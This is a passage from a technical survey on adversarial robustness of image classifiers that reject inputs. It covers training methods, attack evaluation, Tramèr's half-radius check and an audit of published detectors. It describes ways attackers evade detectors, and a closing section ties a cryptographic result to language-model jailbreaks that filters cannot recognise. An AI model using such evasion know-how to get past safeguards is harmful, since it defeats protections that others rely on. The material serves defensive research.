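Determining the label still takes 50 passes, so the total saving is a factor of 39. The combined method approves more images than the full certificate because it includes the proxy's false approvals. The proxy loses much more at larger radii. At r = 0.5, the share of images that are both approved and correct is 28.0 per cent with the proxy, compared with 47.6 per cent with the full certificate.

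The 5 per cent is an average over clean inputs, calibration sets and noise, so the rate can be higher for particular kinds of input. In a CIFAR-10 test at r = 0.12, about 6 per cent of all approvals were false, but for cats and deer the figure was 12 per cent. An attacker who can choose which images to perturb can exploit this difference. An attacker can also submit the same image repeatedly, since the noise is new each time. An altered image with a 5 per cent chance of approval per attempt has a 64 per cent chance of being approved at least once in 20 attempts.

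The factor of two is also lost with the proxy. An approval doesn't prove that the label is constant around the received input, so there is no second radius to add to R. The calibration treats a clean image as safe only if its own certificate covers the whole budget, and the guarantee holds only up to r. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest the method for tasks that can tolerate a bounded error rate, such as auditing large datasets or deciding when to run the full certificate.

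## Training networks that reject, and testing them

Most networks that reject have no certificate. Their developers train them against attacks and then test them with attacks. These tests can expose a failure but can't prove there is none. The training methods differ mainly in whether they add the rejection rule afterwards or learn it together with the labels.

### Rejecting near the boundary of a trained classifier

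Adversarial training searches for the worst perturbation of each training image and minimises the network's average loss on the perturbed images. The loss is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The simplest rejecting network is trained in this way, without regard to rejection, and then rejects every input near its decision boundary.

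Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, analyse this method with two separate errors. Natural error is the share of clean inputs that the classifier mislabels or rejects. Adversarial error is the share for which it accepts some allowed perturbation with a wrong label. They minimise natural error plus λ times adversarial error, where λ expresses how much worse the second is. Let F(s) be the share of clean inputs with a margin below s, giving mislabelled inputs a negative margin equal to minus their distance from the boundary. For a rejection radius r, they prove

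natural error = F(r) and adversarial error ≤ F(ε − r).

This is the m + r rule applied to a distribution of margins. The bound on robust error with rejection is again lowest at r = ε/2, but another radius can be better for the weighted sum. With λ = 1, ε/2 is a good choice if larger margins are more common than smaller ones up to ε. If smaller margins are more common, the bound on the sum is highest at ε/2, and it would be better not to reject at all. For a robustly trained CIFAR-10 network in the paper, a small rejection radius reduced adversarial error more than it increased natural error.

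Besides the search that each answer requires, the method has the drawback that one radius has to suit every input.

### Learning the labels and the rejections together

Laidlaw and Feizi's alternative, CARL (Combined Abstention Robustness Learning), gives the network an additional "reject" class, as in the certified networks of Sheikholeslami and colleagues. The target is again natural error plus λ times adversarial error. Gradient methods can't minimise error counts directly, so CARL replaces them with surrogate losses that change gradually with the network's weights. The loss on a clean image is low only when the network chooses the correct label, while the loss on a perturbed image is low when it either chooses the correct label or rejects. The attacks used in training must therefore search for perturbed images that the network accepts and mislabels.

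On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Laidlaw and Feizi report lower natural and adversarial errors for CARL than for rejecting inputs near the decision boundary. They counted an attack as successful if any of six variants succeeded. One likely reason for the lower errors is that a network that can reject can leave a gap between the perturbation sets of different classes, where an ordinary robust classifier has to fit a winding boundary. CARL networks also usually reject pure noise, which may be far from any decision boundary.

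ATRO, the method of Kato and colleagues, learns two functions. The sign of f(x) gives the label, and the classifier rejects when r(x) ≤ 0. Training aims to minimise the worst loss within the budget, with a constant cost c for each rejection. For a single input with label y = ±1, the surrogate is

Φ((α/2)·(r(x) − y·f(x))) + c·Ψ(−β·r(x)),

where Φ and Ψ are increasing convex functions that are at least 1 whenever their argument is zero or more. The first term is at least 1 for an accepted wrong label, and the second is at least c for a rejection, so the surrogate is never below the true loss. Under attack, Kato and colleagues maximise the two terms separately. This keeps the upper bound valid but can charge one input for two different perturbations.

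If f and r are linear, no search is needed, because the most an ℓ∞ adversary can lower a linear score is ε times the ℓ₁ norm of its weights. But a linear r can only reject inputs on one side of a threshold, and even the example with two points on the line needs a rejection zone in the middle. Adding x² as a feature would solve this, since r(x) = x² − 0.75² rejects exactly the inputs within 0.75 of 0.

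A surrogate that is an upper bound on the true loss can still lead to the wrong decisions. A surrogate is calibrated if minimising it also minimises the true loss. Suppose there is no adversary and the more likely label of an input is wrong with probability e. Rejecting is then better when e is above c. If Φ and Ψ are both the hinge function max(0, 1 + v), minimising the surrogate leads to rejection when e is above cβ/α, so the surrogate is calibrated here only if α = β. With β = 2α and c = 0.1, the classifier would accept labels with up to a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, although rejecting has a lower expected loss above 10 per cent. Calibration is harder to establish with an adversary, because perturbation sets overlap, so the scores at one point can affect the loss for several clean inputs.

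### Training a confidence score

A network can also reject by a confidence threshold, provided training makes its confidence informative under attack. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (Pang et al., 2022) combines the highest probability the network gives to any label with an estimate of the probability it gives to the correct label. When the highest probability is above 1/2, the correct label's probability is above 1/2 if the network's answer is right and below 1/2 if it is wrong. The two scores would therefore separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly in this case if the estimate were exact. Since the correct label is unknown in use, a second output of the network has to learn the estimate, and an adversary can attack that output too.

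Sournac and colleagues propose evidential adversarial training (EV-AT). For each class k, the network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence. Adding 1 to this evidence gives aₖ, and the predicted probability of the class is aₖ divided by the sum of these values over all classes. The classifier rejects an input when the entropy of the probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread, is above a threshold. Training rewards correct labels on clean images and penalises changes in log aₖ between clean and perturbed images. The training attack searches for the perturbation that changes the log aₖ values the most, whether or not the label changes. If no log aₖ moves by more than 0.1, no probability changes by more than a factor of e^0.2 ≈ 1.22.

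The amount of evidence doesn't directly affect rejection, because entropy depends only on the probabilities. The values (9, 1, 2) and (90, 10, 20) give the same entropy, although the second set represents much more evidence. Sournac and colleagues report a better combination of accuracy and uncertainty ranking on CIFAR-10 than earlier adversarial training methods achieved. Their summary figures average results on clean images and under AutoAttack, which looks for wrong labels without considering a rejection rule. An attack aimed at confident mistakes might give a less favourable ranking.

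*Learning to Verify* (2026), a paper on training detectors of adversarial examples, favours combining complementary kinds of model behaviour over relying on one confidence estimate. It also points out that a detector has to recognise attacks it wasn't trained on.

### TLDR: training on the test inputs as well

Palumbo and colleagues turned their theorem on transduction with rejection into a practical method called TLDR (Transductive Learning Defense with Rejection). It trains a network h on n labelled training images and m unlabelled, possibly perturbed test images by minimising

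(1/n)·Σ [L(h(x), y) + max L(h(x′), y)] + (λ/m)·Σ max L(h(z′), label of z).

L is the cross-entropy, the first sum runs over training images x, and the second sum runs over received test images z. Each maximum is taken over the perturbation set of the corresponding image. The first sum rewards correct labels on clean and perturbed training images. The correct labels of the test images are unknown, so the target for each z is the label the network currently gives it. The second sum therefore rewards a constant label around each test image, even if that label is wrong.

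Palumbo and colleagues set λ to 0.176, so the test term has 15 per cent of the total weight, and they add it only in the second half of training. In a small experiment on artificial data with 100 classes, robust accuracy with rejection was 15.3 per cent with the test term from the start, 17.7 per cent with the term added halfway, and 17.1 per cent without it. Enforcing constant labels too early probably makes early mistakes persist.

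After training, TLDR searches for a label change within the rejection radius, using essentially the same approximate search as CPR. The theorem suggests a radius of ε/3, but the experiments use ε/4, which is 2/255 for a budget of 8/255.

Training takes up to twice as long as ordinary adversarial training and has to be repeated for every batch. Palumbo and colleagues recommend batches about as large as the training set. Because of this retraining, the final network does not yet exist when the adversary chooses the perturbations. The adversary may know the method but not the random choices made in training, so it can only attack copies.

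### What a test has to look for

An adequate test checks every image for both failures that count towards robust error with rejection: the classifier rejects or mislabels the clean image, or it accepts an allowed perturbation and gives it the wrong label. For a fixed network, the test can try the clean image and the perturbed ones in turn and count an error if either failure occurs. A transductive learner receives only one version of each image, so the adversary has to guess which images to leave unperturbed, and a wrong guess makes the defence look better than it is.

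Tests built for ordinary classifiers search for any wrong label and often find one just past the decision boundary, where a selective classifier rejects. In the example of the two points on the line, suppose the threshold is at 0, the classifier rejects inputs within 0.75 of it, and the budget is 2. A test that moves −1 to the right and stops at the first wrong label ends near 0. The classifier rejects that input, so the test reports no failure. But the adversary could have moved the point to 0.9, where the classifier accepts it and gives it the wrong label. A test that keeps increasing the loss may find such an input, but only by luck, because it does not search for wrong labels that are stable over the whole rejection radius.

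Palumbo and colleagues measured how much this matters on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They attacked a fixed, adversarially trained network with a rejection rule, and also TLDR. The figures are robust accuracies in per cent, with the rejection option taken into account:

| What the attack looks for | Fixed network with rejection | TLDR, attacked through one copy | TLDR, attacked through repeated retraining |
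|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels (AutoAttack) | 59.2 | 75.6 | – |
| Wrong labels (gradient steps) | 52.4 | 79.4 | 85.3 |
| Wrong labels that the classifier accepts | 45.8 | 78.1 | 73.9 |

AutoAttack overstates the robustness of the fixed network by at least 13.4 percentage points. For TLDR, the attack in the last column retrains the defence ten times on the perturbed batch and updates the perturbations against the networks trained so far. Repeated retraining gives the lowest robustness figure when the attack also takes rejection into account, and the highest when it doesn't. A test of a transductive selective classifier therefore has to account for both retraining and rejection.

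An attack may fail to find adversarial examples because it is weak. One way to check is to modify a network so that it is known to have adversarial examples, and see whether the attack finds them. The rejection-aware attack succeeded in about 97 per cent of these trials on CIFAR-10 and about 94 per cent on MNIST, where the usual pass mark is 95 per cent. The CIFAR-10 result is weaker evidence than it looks, because random sampling alone succeeded in about 82 per cent of trials. The check covers only attacks on fixed networks, not the retraining that an attack on TLDR requires.

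### Results on CIFAR-10

The main comparison of Palumbo and colleagues uses a ResNet-20, a small image network, at the same budget of 8/255. Each method faces the strongest attack they tried against it. The last column is the robust accuracy minus the rejection rate, which gives a lower bound on the share of images that the method labelled correctly under that attack:

| Method | Robust accuracy | Inputs rejected | Labelled correctly, at least |
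|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 44.8% | – | 44.8% |
| Adversarial training with rejection | 63.4% | 38.4% | 25.0% |
| TADV, the best transductive baseline | 54.1% | – | 54.1% |
| Rejectron | 14.5% | 0.0% | 14.5% |
| TLDR | 73.9% | 20.8% | 53.1% |

TLDR has by far the highest robust accuracy, but its guaranteed share of correct labels is about the same as TADV's. Most of its lead over TADV could therefore come from inputs it rejects. This lead is a benefit if rejections do little harm.

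The difference is more extreme on MNIST at a budget of 0.3. Adversarial training with rejection reached 96.8 per cent robust accuracy while rejecting 85.2 per cent of inputs, so it may have labelled as few as 11.6 per cent correctly. The network without rejection labelled 89.7 per cent correctly under attack. Increasing TLDR's rejection radius to the full budget raised its rejection rate on perturbed images to 94.9 per cent, with little change in robust accuracy. Robust accuracy with rejection is therefore hard to interpret without the rejection rate.

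Rejectron's low score is for the practical version of Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, which trains a second network to distinguish training images from test images and rejects whatever looks like a test image. On CIFAR-10, it never rejected anything at the best threshold, and its robust accuracy was close to zero at other thresholds.

The 2024 version of the paper adds results for WideResNet-28-10, a much larger network. Palumbo and colleagues report that TLDR reaches 81.6 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a rejection rate of 11.1 per cent, and 57.9 per cent on CIFAR-100 with a rejection rate of 17.1 per cent. The best classifiers without rejection that they cite reach 71.1 and 42.7 per cent, but those classifiers must label every input, and the adversary can attack them directly.

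### How much comes from seeing the test inputs

To separate the effects of transduction and rejection, Palumbo and colleagues removed the test term, the rejection rule, or both from TLDR. The CIFAR-10 results for the ResNet-20, taking the stronger of two versions of the retraining attack in each case, were:

| | Without the test term | With the test term |
|---|---|---|
| Without rejection | 51.6% | 51.6% |
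| With rejection | 72.5% | 73.9% |

Rejection adds about 21 or 22 percentage points to robust accuracy, while the test term adds 1.4 points with rejection and nothing without it. On MNIST, the test term lowers robust accuracy from 97.5 to 96.7 per cent with rejection and from 93.5 to 90.0 per cent without it.

TLDR without its test term is nearly the same as adversarial training with rejection, yet it scores 72.5 per cent instead of 63.4. The training losses differ slightly, but the attack is probably the main reason. In the ablation, the adversary works through retrained copies, whereas the 63.4 per cent comes from a direct attack on the finished network. A similar gap appears without rejection (51.6 versus 44.8 per cent). Learning from the test images therefore seems to account for only about 1.4 points of TLDR's 10.5-point lead over adversarial training with rejection. Most of the rest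 may come from the adversary's not having the final network. A developer could also get this advantage by retraining an ordinary network after the perturbations were fixed.

### Figures that do not agree

Adversarial training with rejection has a robust accuracy of 63.4 per cent in the main comparison but 45.8 per cent in the comparison of attacks. Both figures are for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 under the same kind of rejection-aware attack, and both appear in the 2023 and 2024 versions. The 2024 version also gives 56.4 per cent, but for a network trained at 4/255.

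How much rejection seems to achieve depends on which figure for adversarial training with rejection is used, 63.4 or 45.8 per cent. Adversarial training alone reaches 44.8 per cent, so rejection adds either 18.6 points or only 1.0. TLDR's lead over adversarial training with rejection is likewise either 10.5 or 28.1 points. Different training runs or settings might explain the discrepancy. Until someone resolves it, the 63.4 per cent figure is not firm evidence of how much rejection adds to a fixed network.

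TLDR's MNIST results also differ between tables. The main comparison reports a robust accuracy of 97.2 per cent with 12.6 per cent of inputs rejected, while the ablation reports 96.7 per cent with 58.8 per cent rejected. The accuracies are close, but the rejection rates differ enough to matter to a user.

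## Checking a claim against the half-radius benchmark

Attacking a detector requires access to the network and a lot of computation, but a reader who has only the published error rates can check a claim with far less work by using the factor of two. Tramèr's converse construction implies that if a detector reaches some robust accuracy at budget ε, an ordinary classifier can reach the same accuracy at ε/2. If no known classifier comes close to the claimed accuracy at ε/2, the test of the detector was probably too weak.

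Tramèr illustrates this with two hypothetical CIFAR-10 defences. The first always gives a label and is claimed to have 90 per cent robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The second may reject inputs and is claimed to have 90 per cent at 8/255. Apart from computing time, the two claims are equivalent. Most researchers would have doubted the first claim in 2022, when the highest known figure was about 79 per cent, but the second was harder to judge.

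### From reported rates to a bound

Papers on detectors often report three separate rates instead of robust error with rejection:

- The clean error is the share of clean inputs that the underlying classifier mislabels.
- The false-positive rate is the share of clean inputs that the detector rejects.
- The false-negative rate is the share of adversarial examples that the detector accepts.

Tramèr adds them up to get a bound:

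robust error with rejection ≤ clean error + false-positive rate + false-negative rate.

The three rates cover every kind of failure that counts towards the error. Their sum counts some inputs twice, so the true error may be lower. The false-negative rate covers only the attacks tested in the paper, so the result is what the paper claims and not a proven bound.

The whole check has five steps:

1. Take the false-positive and false-negative rates at the same rejection threshold. If the paper gives several thresholds, use the one with the smallest sum.
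2. Add the clean error and subtract the total from 100 per cent. This is the robust accuracy with rejection that the paper claims, at least.
3. Halve the budget and keep the norm.
4. Find the best robust accuracy of any ordinary classifier at the halved budget, measured with strong attacks.
5. If the claim is clearly higher, treat it as suspect until someone has attacked the detector with its rejection rule in mind.

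Some papers report only an AUC, the area under the curve of detection rate against false-positive rate. The check requires both rates at a single threshold, but the AUC averages over all thresholds, so the check can't use it.

### A worked case

Tramèr's most detailed CIFAR-10 example is a 2021 detector by Raghuram and colleagues. The classifier had an error of 5 per cent on clean images. The detector had a false-negative rate of at most 19 per cent, at a false-positive rate of at most 20 per cent, against adaptive attacks (those that take the detector into account) with an ℓ₂ budget of 4. These errors add up to at most 5 + 19 + 20 = 44 per cent, so the claimed robust accuracy with rejection is at least 56 per cent. If the images behind the three error rates overlapped completely, only 20 per cent would fail and the claim would be 80 per cent. The check uses the lower figure, which favours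 the detector.

The best classifier that Tramèr knew of had a robust accuracy of 10 per cent at half the budget, a radius of 2. A classifier would do as well by giving every image the same label. The detector's results imply that a classifier exists with more than five times that robust accuracy. Tramèr concludes that the attack was very unlikely to be close to the worst case and that stronger attacks can probably break the detector. If they can't, he writes, the paper should have claimed a major advance in robust classification.

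The benchmark of 10 per cent may be too low. Tramèr took all his CIFAR-10 benchmarks from one 2021 work, and a network trained for small perturbations usually does badly on much larger ones. A network trained for an ℓ₂ budget of 2 might do better. One of his MNIST benchmarks is 0 per cent, although a classifier that gives every image the same label would reach about 10 per cent. But the CIFAR-10 benchmark would have to be 46 percentage points too low to make the CIFAR-10 claim unremarkable.

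### The audit of 14 detectors

Tramèr applied the check to 14 detectors published between 2017 and 2021. He chose them partly because their results were easy to convert, so they are not a random sample. Two of the detectors had results on two datasets, which makes 16 claims:

| Dataset | Detector's budget | Claimed with rejection, at least | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
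| MNIST | ℓ₂, 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| MNIST | ℓ₂, 8.9 | 74% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ₂, 1.7 | 90% | 66% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ₂, 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ₂, 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ₂, 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 96% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 26/255 | 80% | 44% |
| ImageNet | ℓ₂, 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 68% | 55% |
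| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 30% | 55% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 10/255 | 76% | 30% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 26/255 | 7% | 5% |

For 12 of the 14 detectors, the claims imply a classifier better than the best one known. Tramèr describes these classifiers as far beyond the state of the art, which is true of most but not all of them. Eleven claims exceed the benchmark by more than 10 percentage points, but three exceed it by only 2, 4 and 7 points. Gaps that small could come from the choice of benchmark network.

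The claims were inflated mainly because most of the papers tested only fixed attacks, which are designed to fool the classifier but not to evade the detector. Some papers used adaptive attacks, but probably weak ones. Targeting the detector can make attacks much more effective at evading it. In *Learning to Verify*, attacks aimed directly at four standard detection scores got between 98 and 100 per cent of the successful CIFAR-10 adversarial examples past the detector. Other researchers later broke a number of the audited detectors with stronger attacks, as one would expect from the check.

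The claims for two detectors passed. Roth and colleagues (2019) claimed robust accuracy of at least 66 per cent on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, when the best ordinary classifier had 79 per cent at 4/255. The claim for the other detector was 30 per cent on ImageNet, against a benchmark of 55 per cent. Passing means only that the claim would not imply a breakthrough, and the detector could still fail under a better attack.

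### The check with current figures

RobustBench, a public ranking of robust networks, measures accuracy under AutoAttack and also lists any lower figure that another attack has produced. In April 2026, its best CIFAR-10 network at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 was one that Bartoldson and colleagues published in 2024, with a clean accuracy of 93.68 per cent and a robust accuracy of 73.71 per cent. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists it first. A modified version of the same network scored 75.28 per cent under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to the modification reduced this to 73.10 per cent, so the benchmark should be the lower figure.

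A detector tested at 8/255 needs a benchmark at 4/255. At 4/255, the robust accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' network must lie between its robust accuracy at 8/255, 73.71 per cent, and its accuracy on clean images, 93.68 per cent, because reducing the budget can't lower robust accuracy or raise it above clean accuracy. Tramèr already had a network with about 79 per cent at 4/255 in 2022, so the benchmark is at least that high. Attacking the newer network at 4/255 would show where in the range its accuracy falls.

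A recent figure can be a poor benchmark. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 62.12 per cent under AutoAttack at 4/255, but it uses a fast form of adversarial training that takes a single gradient step per image. Using this figure as the benchmark would wrongly flag the 66 per cent claim that passed Tramèr's audit.

Tramèr's verdicts on the CIFAR-10 detectors with ℓ∞ budgets still hold when the newer network is the benchmark. The claims of 81 per cent at 20/255 and 80 per cent at 26/255 imply classifiers with those accuracies at 10/255 and 13/255. The network's accuracy is at most 73.71 per cent at both of these radii. The claim of 96 per cent at 4/255 is higher than even the network's clean accuracy.

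*Learning to Verify* reports the rates needed to check a 2026 detector. The detector leaves an ordinary classifier unchanged and adds a second network, the verifier, which is trained to assess the classifier's answers. It rejects an input when the verifier gives the classifier's label too low a probability. On CIFAR-10, the classifier had a clean error of 7.02 per cent and the detector had a false-positive rate of 5.55 per cent. Three adaptive attacks at 8/255 had false-negative rates between 57.10 and 57.50 per cent. The clean error, the false-positive rate and the highest false-negative rate add up to 70.07 per cent, so the claim is at least 29.9 per cent. The detector passes easily because this is far below 79 per cent.

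Two details of the test change this figure in opposite directions. The attacks started only from images that the classifier had labelled correctly, so a rate of 57.5 per cent corresponds to at most 53.5 per cent of all images, which raises the figure to about 34 per cent. But each attack aimed at one chosen wrong label, while an image counts towards robust error with rejection if an attack succeeds with any of the nine wrong labels. An adversary who tried all nine might reduce the figure to well below 30 per cent.

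At an ℓ₂ budget of 3.0, the same detector had a false-negative rate of 95.63 per cent. The three rates then add up to 108.2 per cent. Because this upper limit on the error is above 100 per cent, there is no claim to check.

It is also worth comparing a detector with the best ordinary classifier at the full budget, because rejection gains nothing if that classifier does better. At 8/255, the robust accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' network is more than twice the rates guaranteed in *Learning to Verify*. The comparison is not quite fair, because the verifier protects a small existing network without retraining it, while the larger network was trained on 300 million synthetic images. Still, a new CIFAR-10 detector at 8/255 would need more than 73.71 per cent to improve on the best network without rejection, and a claim above 94 per cent would imply a classifier more robust at 4/255 than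 that network could be. At 16/255, any claim above 73.71 per cent would already be suspect.

### Does the implied classifier's computing time matter?

The check can cast doubt on a claim but can't refute it, because the implied classifier relies on an intractable search. A detector could be as good as claimed even if nobody can build a practical classifier to match it.

Tramèr replies that the implied classifier would still be surprising. People easily recognise slightly altered images, so the existence of some robust classifier is expected, but the construction gives a specific one that needs no extra training data, and he thinks robust classifiers lack data. As evidence, he cites a 2018 proof by Schmidt and colleagues that, for an artificial task with Gaussian data, greater robustness requires more examples however much computation is available. He also points out that the implied classifier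 uses unlimited computation only when it answers, so it should be weaker than one that also had unlimited computation during training.

Known exceptions include tasks that Garg et al. and Bubeck et al. constructed using cryptography, where computation is the obstacle to robust learning. Tramèr considers these tasks unnatural and argues that some efficient process must exist for robustly classifying ordinary images, because human vision is robust on them. But the existence of such a process doesn't show that current training methods lack only data.

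Progress since 2022 is mixed evidence for the claim that only data matters. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the best networks struggled to exceed 67 per cent on CIFAR-10, and the best figure is now 73.71. The network that reached it trained on 300 million synthetic images, which RobustBench does not count as extra data. If the gain came mainly from these images, computation partly made up for a shortage of real photographs, which would weaken the claim. But the computation went into producing images and training on them, and nobody has shown that a long search at prediction time would have a similar effect. A large gap between a claimed result and the benchmark therefore remains a good reason for suspicion, and only an attack on the detector can settle whether the result holds.

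### Where the check does not apply

The check is of little use for certified detectors, whose figures are proven and so can't result from a weak attack. It doesn't apply to patches or to an adversary who can only add features, because the converse construction covers neither. For an adversary who may replace one word of a text, the benchmark is just the best clean accuracy, because half a replacement rounds down to none.

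The check also does not apply to transductive methods such as TLDR. Tramèr's construction queries one fixed selective classifier at many nearby inputs, but TLDR trains a new network for each batch. Good results on a perturbed batch do not show how the network trained on it would label the original clean images, and the construction depends on those labels. TLDR's 81.6 per cent on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is slightly above the 2022 benchmark of 79, but this is no reason to doubt the result.

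### Detection and mitigation without a perturbation budget

*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) compares two kinds of defence. It limits the samples and computation each side can use, but not the size of the perturbation. The defender first publishes a model, and the attacker studies it and sends a batch of inputs. In defence by detection, the defender must flag the batch if the published model makes too many errors on it. In defence by mitigation, the defender may compute new answers after seeing the batch, and may still flag it. Both kinds of defence may flag natural inputs only rarely.

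Gluch and Goldwasser prove that, for classification, a detection defence exists exactly when a mitigation defence does. A detection defence becomes a mitigation defence if it returns the published model's answers along with its flag. To turn a mitigation defence into a detection defence, the defender runs it in the background and flags the batch if the mitigation defence does, or if its answers differ from the published model's on more than a share 4η of the inputs, where η is the allowed error rate. On natural inputs, both sets of answers usually have an error of at most 2η, so they rarely differ on more than 4η of the inputs. If the published model errs on more than 7η of an adversarial batch and the answers differ on at most 4η, the mitigation defence must have erred on more than 3η without flagging the batch, which its guarantee makes unlikely.

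This conversion is efficient, unlike Tramèr's, but it doesn't strengthen the half-radius check. A mitigation defence may still flag inputs, so neither direction of the proof produces a classifier that must answer on every input. The objection about computing time still applies.

The proof also depends on each input having only one correct answer. In a generative task, such as writing text, two good models can give different valid answers, so a disagreement is no sign of an error. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a generative task that a defender can protect by mitigation but not by detection, assuming that certain cryptographic tools exist:

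1. Each input has a level k and contains a proof that someone holds k different digital signatures. A valid answer is a similar proof for about k + √k signatures. New signatures come only from training samples, so a model trained on K samples fails somewhat above level K.
2. The attacker starts with an easy input and feeds each answer back to the model as the next input. After about √K rounds, this produces an input that is too hard for the model.
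3. The attacker encrypts that input. Natural inputs are often encrypted too, so no detector can tell that this one is unusually hard.
4. A defender who may still compute after receiving the input draws about √K fresh samples, which provide enough new signatures to answer it.

The task is artificial, and the result doesn't show that detection fails on ordinary generative tasks. Gluch and Goldwasser relate the result to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a language model's safeguards. It suggests that computation or data used after a prompt arrives could help when a filter can't recognise a jailbreak.

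The current version has a new title and a third author, Struss. It adds a second generative task, which uses the steps of a long computation instead of signatures, so the defender needs more computing time instead of more samples. It keeps the argument that a defence can flag disagreements in classification, but the main classification result is now a dichotomy. Every task that a small enough learner can master has either a defence or a transferable attack, which fools all defenders of limited size with inputs that they can hardly tell from natural ones. The winning side may need roughly the square of the other side's computation. The dichotomy fails for generative tasks, because the new task has neither a transferable attack nor a defence that fixes its model in advance.

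The current version also weakens the definition of detection. The 2025 definition required the defender to leave natural inputs unflagged with high probability. Now the defender may flag any share of natural inputs, as long as it flags adversarial ones at a different rate. Suppose a task can be learned with 1 per cent error and a 1 per cent chance of failure. With the parameters the paper suggests, a defence then counts as successful if each attacker either causes errors less than about 25 per cent of the time or changes the flagging rate by at least 0.005 percentage points. A flagging rule that barely met the second condition would be useless for deciding which inputs to reject.
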